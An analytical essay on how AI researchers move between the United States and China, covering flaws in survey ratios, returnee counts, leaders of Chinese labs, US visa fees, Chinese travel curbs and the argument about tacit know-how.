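Ma and Yang report a "balance of talent flows" between the United States and China of 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. Both figures are easy to misunderstand. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) misread the 30 to 1 figure as meaning that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, one had moved from the United States to China. The summary of *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times story in The Straits Times, could lead readers to the same mistake: "only one in China made the opposite journey."

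The ratio compares the number of China-educated people working in the United States with the number of US-educated people working in China, where "educated" refers to the first degree. Someone who went from Tsinghua to a doctorate in Pittsburgh and then home to Beijing is China-educated and working in China, so the ratio excludes them. A ratio that counted returnees would be very different. In Sheehan and Zhuang's group of 100, 87 stayed and ten went to China, about nine to one.

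The fall from 46 to 30 is also weak evidence of a real change, because the 2022 sample was much smaller than the 2025 one. The 2025 ratio of 30 to 1 works out to about 50 US-educated people in China. If the 2022 sample was about the size of the 2019 one, 46 to 1 would work out to two or three people, and one more would have changed the ratio a great deal.

The other figure is a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025, alongside a net loss of 1,729 for China. Each number appears to be the people in the sample who work in a country minus those who took their first degree there, not a year's migration. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) gives the exact sample size as 10,280, and The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the workplace shares as 34.2% for the United States and 40.6% for China. By those shares, 3,516 people worked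 in the United States. About 1,336 had been undergraduates there, so the gain is 2,180. For China, 4,174 workers minus 5,860 graduates is a loss of 1,686. Both results are within rounding error of the published numbers.

If that is right, China's loss of 1,729 includes people who left 20 years ago, and more researchers could still have arrived in China than left in 2025. None of the three rounds measures moves in a single year.

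### Who the surveys miss

OpenAI and Anthropic publish little of their main work at conferences, so many of the people who build the most capable American models are missing from the sample. The credits for GPT-5 suggest that a fair number of them have Chinese degrees. DeepSeek publishes more openly. This difference probably causes surveys to understate the American share of top researchers and overstate China's retention rate, though nobody has measured by how much.

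Company researchers may also be harder to trace. Google was the top workplace in 2022, but Peking University, Tsinghua and KAIST, a South Korean university, took the first three places in Ma and Yang's ranking for 2025. KrASIA cites a different count of the same conference, by a group called AI World, in which Google comes second. Google's fall in Ma and Yang's ranking may be partly due to which authors had full career histories.

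The survey also gives a student who ran some of the experiments the same weight as the person who had the idea. A country can therefore lead in total authors but trail among the few hundred people whom frontier labs compete to hire, as China did in MacroPolo's 2022 data.

Like the rosters, the surveys are slow to reflect policy changes, and the official stay rates stop in 2023. Newer evidence is not specific to AI. Zhang (2026), citing the American Institute of Physics, reports that foreign citizens who finished American physics doctorates in 2025 left the country at nearly double the previous year's rate. *"Sharp" Fall in Research Mobility Between EU, US and China* (Asaf, 2026) describes a European Commission report on researchers in general, in which more of those leaving China chose Europe than the United States for the first time. If AI researchers are doing the same, the number of China-educated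 authors in America could stop growing, and a survey of the 2025 conference would be too early to detect it.

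## Researchers who return to China and what Chinese labs owe them

Most of the evidence on AI researchers who have returned to China since 2025 comes from newspapers. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that more than 30 researchers had moved from leading US labs to Chinese companies within a year. The figure appears to come from headhunters, who know the market but see only part of it and earn more when companies believe that star researchers are ready to move. It also leaves out the China-educated researchers who joined US labs in the same year, so nobody can tell from it whether their number in the US fell.

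Thirty is a small number by the standards of the Chinese job market. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that over the past year nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its foundation models, and roughly 30 of them joined Tencent. Tencent alone may have hired about as many people from one domestic rival as all Chinese companies hired from the leading US labs. The 30 from US labs could still matter a great deal if they were senior.

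### Firmer counts

The best count of returning scientists leaves out AI. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, summarises a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru and three co-authors. They searched more than 600,000 papers from selective journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences for ethnically Chinese authors whose affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. They found nearly 10,000 such moves, more than half of them from the United States. The annual number rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022.

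Ru and colleagues infer ethnicity from names, so some of their "returnees" may have grown up in Singapore or California. Tracking people by affiliation can also merge researchers who share a name, a problem that spoiled many of the DeepSeek records. But this kind of error would have to grow enormously to produce a 45-fold rise by itself, so the increase is probably mostly real.

Official student figures are larger but less useful, because they cover every subject and every destination. China's education ministry counted 570,600 students who went abroad in 2025 and 535,600 who came back, according to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg Businessweek article. Many of these students probably took one-year master's degrees and never planned to stay abroad, so the totals can nearly balance even though more than 80% of Chinese graduates of American doctoral programmes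 stay in the US.

The Economist's survey of NeurIPS 2025 allows a rough estimate of the return rate in AI. At least one in ten China-educated authors worked in China without having done graduate study there. They make up at least a quarter of all China-educated authors who did no graduate study in China, though some of them may have no graduate degree. According to *The Great AI Return* (2026), an anonymous blog post from AI Domain News, The Economist put the return rate among Chinese AI researchers with overseas graduate degrees at only 12% in 2019 and higher in 2025. If the post is right, returning has become considerably more common.

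That is compatible with the finding that only ten of 100 researchers at US institutions in 2019 had moved to China by 2025, because The Economist's group includes people who studied in Europe or Singapore and recent graduates who never took an American job. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, quoted by KrASIA, guessed that 30% of the AI researchers in their circle went back. This is one person's impression, but it is closer to the newer figure than to the older one.

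Lists of famous returnees add little. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026), for example, contains no evidence about the staff of frontier labs. It says that "dozens" made the move in the first half of the year, and its ten examples include a black-hole physicist, a neurobiologist who studies smell, and Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Ling Haibin, who built the first mobile app for identifying plants, does work in AI, but he moved from Stony Brook University to Westlake University.

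### Yang Zhilin, Wu Yonghui and the two Yao Shunyus

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. He interned at Google and Meta and finished a four-year doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), Apple wanted to hire him and he could have had postdoctoral posts at Stanford or MIT. When his supervisor told an Apple executive that Yang was going home, the executive suggested that he work in Apple's Beijing office, but Yang wanted to start a company. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which observers ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $35 billion that summer.

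Yang is a much better example of what a Chinese lab can gain from one American doctorate than of America's recent loss of appeal. Writers often use him to illustrate that loss, as in Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, a summary of a New York Times article. But he went back in 2019, when 37% of China-educated NeurIPS authors worked in China, so his return is poor evidence of a recent change.

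Wu Yonghui left later and at a more senior level. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Riverside, and joined Google in 2008. He was first author on the 2016 paper about Google's neural translation system and later worked on Gemini. In early 2025 he moved to ByteDance to lead basic research at Seed.

Yao Shunyu went from Tsinghua to a doctorate at Princeton, and then to OpenAI. Tencent hired him in 2025 and made him its chief AI scientist. Another researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google the same year. He also studied at Tsinghua, but his doctorate is in physics, from Stanford. A database or newspaper count could mistake the two for one researcher who left OpenAI, Anthropic and the United States within a few months.

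### Why they go back

Pay is usually a reason to stay in America. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports that packages in Silicon Valley are often two or three times those at China's big technology companies. The gap may be narrower for a few stars. ChinaTechNews puts top pay for AI specialists in China at 20 million yuan a year, about $2.8 million, and Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that a robotics start-up advertised $18 million for a chief scientist. The start-up may not have paid that much, however, and Meta was offering more in 2025.

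Founders have different incentives to return. Shenzhen offers eligible returning entrepreneurs up to one million yuan, and a district of Beijing offers housing, offices and capital. Guo Yichen, a founder who studied at Berkeley and Harvard, told Bloomberg that an American education carries weight with Chinese investors that it would never have in Silicon Valley. Guo is only partly a returnee, since he lives in Singapore and spends half his time in Beijing. His account is evidence of demand for US-trained people, though investors may be paying for prestige as much as skill.

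Many returnees also say they could not expect to lead in America. Times Higher Education describes a "bamboo ceiling", the barriers to promotion that Asian staff face. Zhang Kai, a biologist who left Yale, gave a similar reason. It is unclear how far this applies to AI companies, since Shengjia Zhao became chief scientist of Meta's new division at about 30. But few people anywhere lead an entire company's research, and Tencent gave that job to a man who had finished his doctorate only the year before.

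The improvement in Chinese labs probably matters more than either of the other reasons, because researchers can now act on those without giving up the best work. Matt Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, but by 2025 China had plenty of such work. ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou all ran recruiting booths at NeurIPS in San Diego that year. A Princeton student who was considering ByteDance also said that frontier work was now available at home. Such jobs are limited, though. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on training foundation models from scratch.

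Some researchers return for personal reasons unrelated to either country's policy. One, who had lived apart from his wife while studying at MIT, joined the Chinese lab Zhipu and said on a podcast that he had come back for her.

### American visas

Two American rules come up often in this debate, and they affect different people. The older, a presidential proclamation of May 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers whom US officials connect with institutions that support China's military. The government has not published a list of these institutions, but people generally assume that it includes Beihang University, where Zhihong Shao of DeepSeek earned his first degree. The proclamation has no expiry date, and President Biden kept it. It mostly stops people from entering the United States, so it would raise the share of researchers who stay in China but not the number who return.

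The newer rule is a $100,000 fee on certain new applications for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. President Trump imposed it in September 2025, and its legal position has been confused ever since:

- In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin voided the fee in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*.
- An appeals court then refused to restore it while the government appealed, as Law360's *1st Circ. Won't Stay Decision Blocking $100K H-1B Visa Fee* reports.
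- In September Trump extended it to 21 September 2027 anyway (The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026)).
- The Department of Homeland Security proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rule-making process, with comments due by 24 September (Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026)).

As of late September, the original fee had a new expiry date but a court order against it, and its replacement was only a proposal. Even in force, the fee would be a minor cost to a company that pays researchers millions, though a larger burden for a university department or a small start-up. Under guidance from October 2025, it also did not apply to most people already in the United States on student visas, as Chinese doctoral graduates usually are.

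The uncertainty may do more harm than the fee. The Texas student told KrASIA that holders of O-1 visas, for people of extraordinary ability, should be safe, but that nobody could be sure what Trump would do. The administration has also begun revoking the visas of Chinese students with ties to China's government. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* notes that some returning scientists blame their departure on biased enforcement of espionage laws. People who want to return have good reason to mention grievances in public and not mention a good offer, so their statements are weak evidence of how much each contributed.

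### Chinese limits on travel

China has made leaving harder too. In March 2025 its government reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any foreign trip, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported that the government had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives. Citing that report, 黃 (2026) notes in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* that this is not a complete ban on travel and that it is unclear whether every restricted person's family must follow the same rule.

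Reports of these restrictions rely on anonymous sources, but a related regulation is public. Since 15 September 2026, China has been able to stop citizens from leaving if they break its technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) also reports an official assurance that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear.

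The rules could work against the policy of attracting people home. A researcher at Google who is thinking about a job in Hangzhou now has to consider that he might not be free to visit his old colleagues, or to leave again if he changes his mind. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays a similar warning from Bloomberg that ambitious people in China may feel they must choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. The rules also make future surveys harder to interpret. If China's retention rate rises again in 2027, some of the increase may come from people who wanted to leave but could not.

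### Where the leaders of Chinese labs trained

Even a few returnees could be important if they run the labs. The table lists lab leaders from 2025 and early 2026. The degrees listed for Wu, Yao, Zhou, Lin and Tang are those generally reported and are less well documented than Yang's and Liang's. A dash means no known job or internship at a company in the United States.

| Lab | Leader | Graduate training | US company experience |
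|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder | Zhejiang University | — |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, founder | Carnegie Mellon University | Google, Meta (internships) |
| ByteDance Seed | Wu Yonghui, head of basic research | University of California, Riverside | Google |
| Tencent | Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist | Princeton University | OpenAI |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Zhou Jingren, executive in charge | Columbia University | Microsoft |
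| Alibaba (Qwen) | Lin Junyang, technical lead | Peking University | — |
| Zhipu | Tang Jie, co-founder | Tsinghua University | — |

Three of the six labs had a US-trained person in the top technical job, two had a China-trained one, and Alibaba had one of each. US-trained people made up a far larger share of these leaders than of the workforce, which was mostly trained in China. A lab can therefore hire nearly all its engineers from Chinese universities and still rely on experience gained in the US to decide what to build and how.

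Seven names are too few for a percentage to mean much, and picking one leader for a team of hundreds is somewhat arbitrary. The balance might look different if the table had listed Zhipu's chief executive or Moonshot's other founders. More seriously, a company's choice of a US-trained leader does not prove that it needed one. ByteDance and Tencent are rich enough to hire almost anyone. DeepSeek and Zhipu built competitive models under leaders trained in China, which is direct evidence that an American background is not essential.

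Defenders of the self-sufficiency claim also point out that today's leaders trained when Chinese universities were weaker. Wu finished his doctorate in 2008, when a Chinese student interested in machine learning had few good places to study at home. On this view, the leaders of 2035 are now doctoral students at Tsinghua and Zhejiang, and the share of leaders trained in America will fall as they rise. This argument is convincing for Wu and Zhou, but less so for Yao, who studied at Princeton from 2019 to 2024, when Chinese graduate schools were already strong.

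Yao's case suggests that Chinese companies may value returnees' work at American companies more than their American degrees. Tencent could find good doctoral graduates in Beijing, but not many people who had worked at OpenAI. Wu similarly brought about 17 years of experience at Google. If this experience is what attracts Chinese labs, they depend more on American companies than on American universities, and better doctoral programmes in China will not replace it. University training is the main factor only in Yang's case, since his time at Google and Meta was short.

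### The know-how argument

Building a large model takes a lot of unwritten knowledge, such as which data mixtures failed, how to recover an unstable training run, and which published ideas stop working at scale. People take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. The know-how argument is that Chinese labs have received a steady supply of it through returnees and would fall behind if that movement stopped, even with excellent universities.

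The best evidence comes from the working paper by Ru and colleagues, which looks at scientists in China who already had co-authors abroad and then worked with a returnee for the first time. A citation-based measure of their research quality rose by about 8% in the year of the first joint paper and about 15% three years on. Because these scientists already had foreign contacts, the gain is probably not just the benefit of working with someone overseas. Ru and colleagues also link one extra returnee at a typical institution to a 17% gain among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee. This second result is more doubtful because improving departments both attract returnees and hire better local staff, and adjusting for a department's past strength may not remove the problem.

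The gains were mostly in chemistry and physics. They were weaker or absent in the life sciences, where returnees fell behind similar colleagues who had stayed in America. So returnees do not automatically help, and nobody has measured the same effect in AI labs, where much of the important work never appears in a journal.

The Chinese government seems to believe that technical staff have valuable know-how that isn't in published papers, and that China, too, can lose it when they leave. Its rules on outbound investment, in force since July 2026, restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. In April the government blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, apparently for similar reasons.

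Moves between Chinese companies weaken the argument that China relies on American training. When about 30 people go from ByteDance to Tencent, they take the methods of a lab that has trained its own large models. ChinaTechNews counts more than 100 senior departures from the big internet companies in a year and describes those companies as training grounds for the rest of the industry. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg reports that much of China's elite AI talent developed at home after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Know-how that a few returnees brought back can spread widely as people change companies.

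Knowledge from US labs cannot spread in China until someone brings it there or works it out independently. If OpenAI finds a better training method next year, a researcher who left in 2025 will not know it. If researchers stopped moving between the two countries altogether, Chinese labs would therefore probably lose little at first and more over time, unless they were making comparable discoveries themselves. ByteDance can also limit the loss by employing US-trained researchers at its offices in San Jose and Seattle. Those who never return to China do not appear in counts of returnees.

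### American training and American papers

Chinese labs also use American research that reached them without anyone travelling. DeepSeek's engineers, like everyone else who builds large language models, started from the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Learning from that paper does not make someone US-trained, since a student in Hangzhou could read it on the same day as a student at Stanford.

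DeepSeek relied on American research, but this does not prove the stronger and much more controversial claim that China still needs American training. Critics of the self-sufficiency claim sometimes treat it as proof, but American labs also rely on published Chinese research, including DeepSeek's papers.

Policy changes would also affect the two kinds of reliance differently. If the United States stopped admitting Chinese students, Chinese labs could still read the papers American universities publish. If American companies stopped publishing their research, Chinese students at Princeton and students in Beijing would both lose access to it, and working at those companies would become the main way to learn it. This is already largely the case with OpenAI and Anthropic, so someone with Yao's experience is more valuable to Tencent than someone with only a Princeton doctorate.
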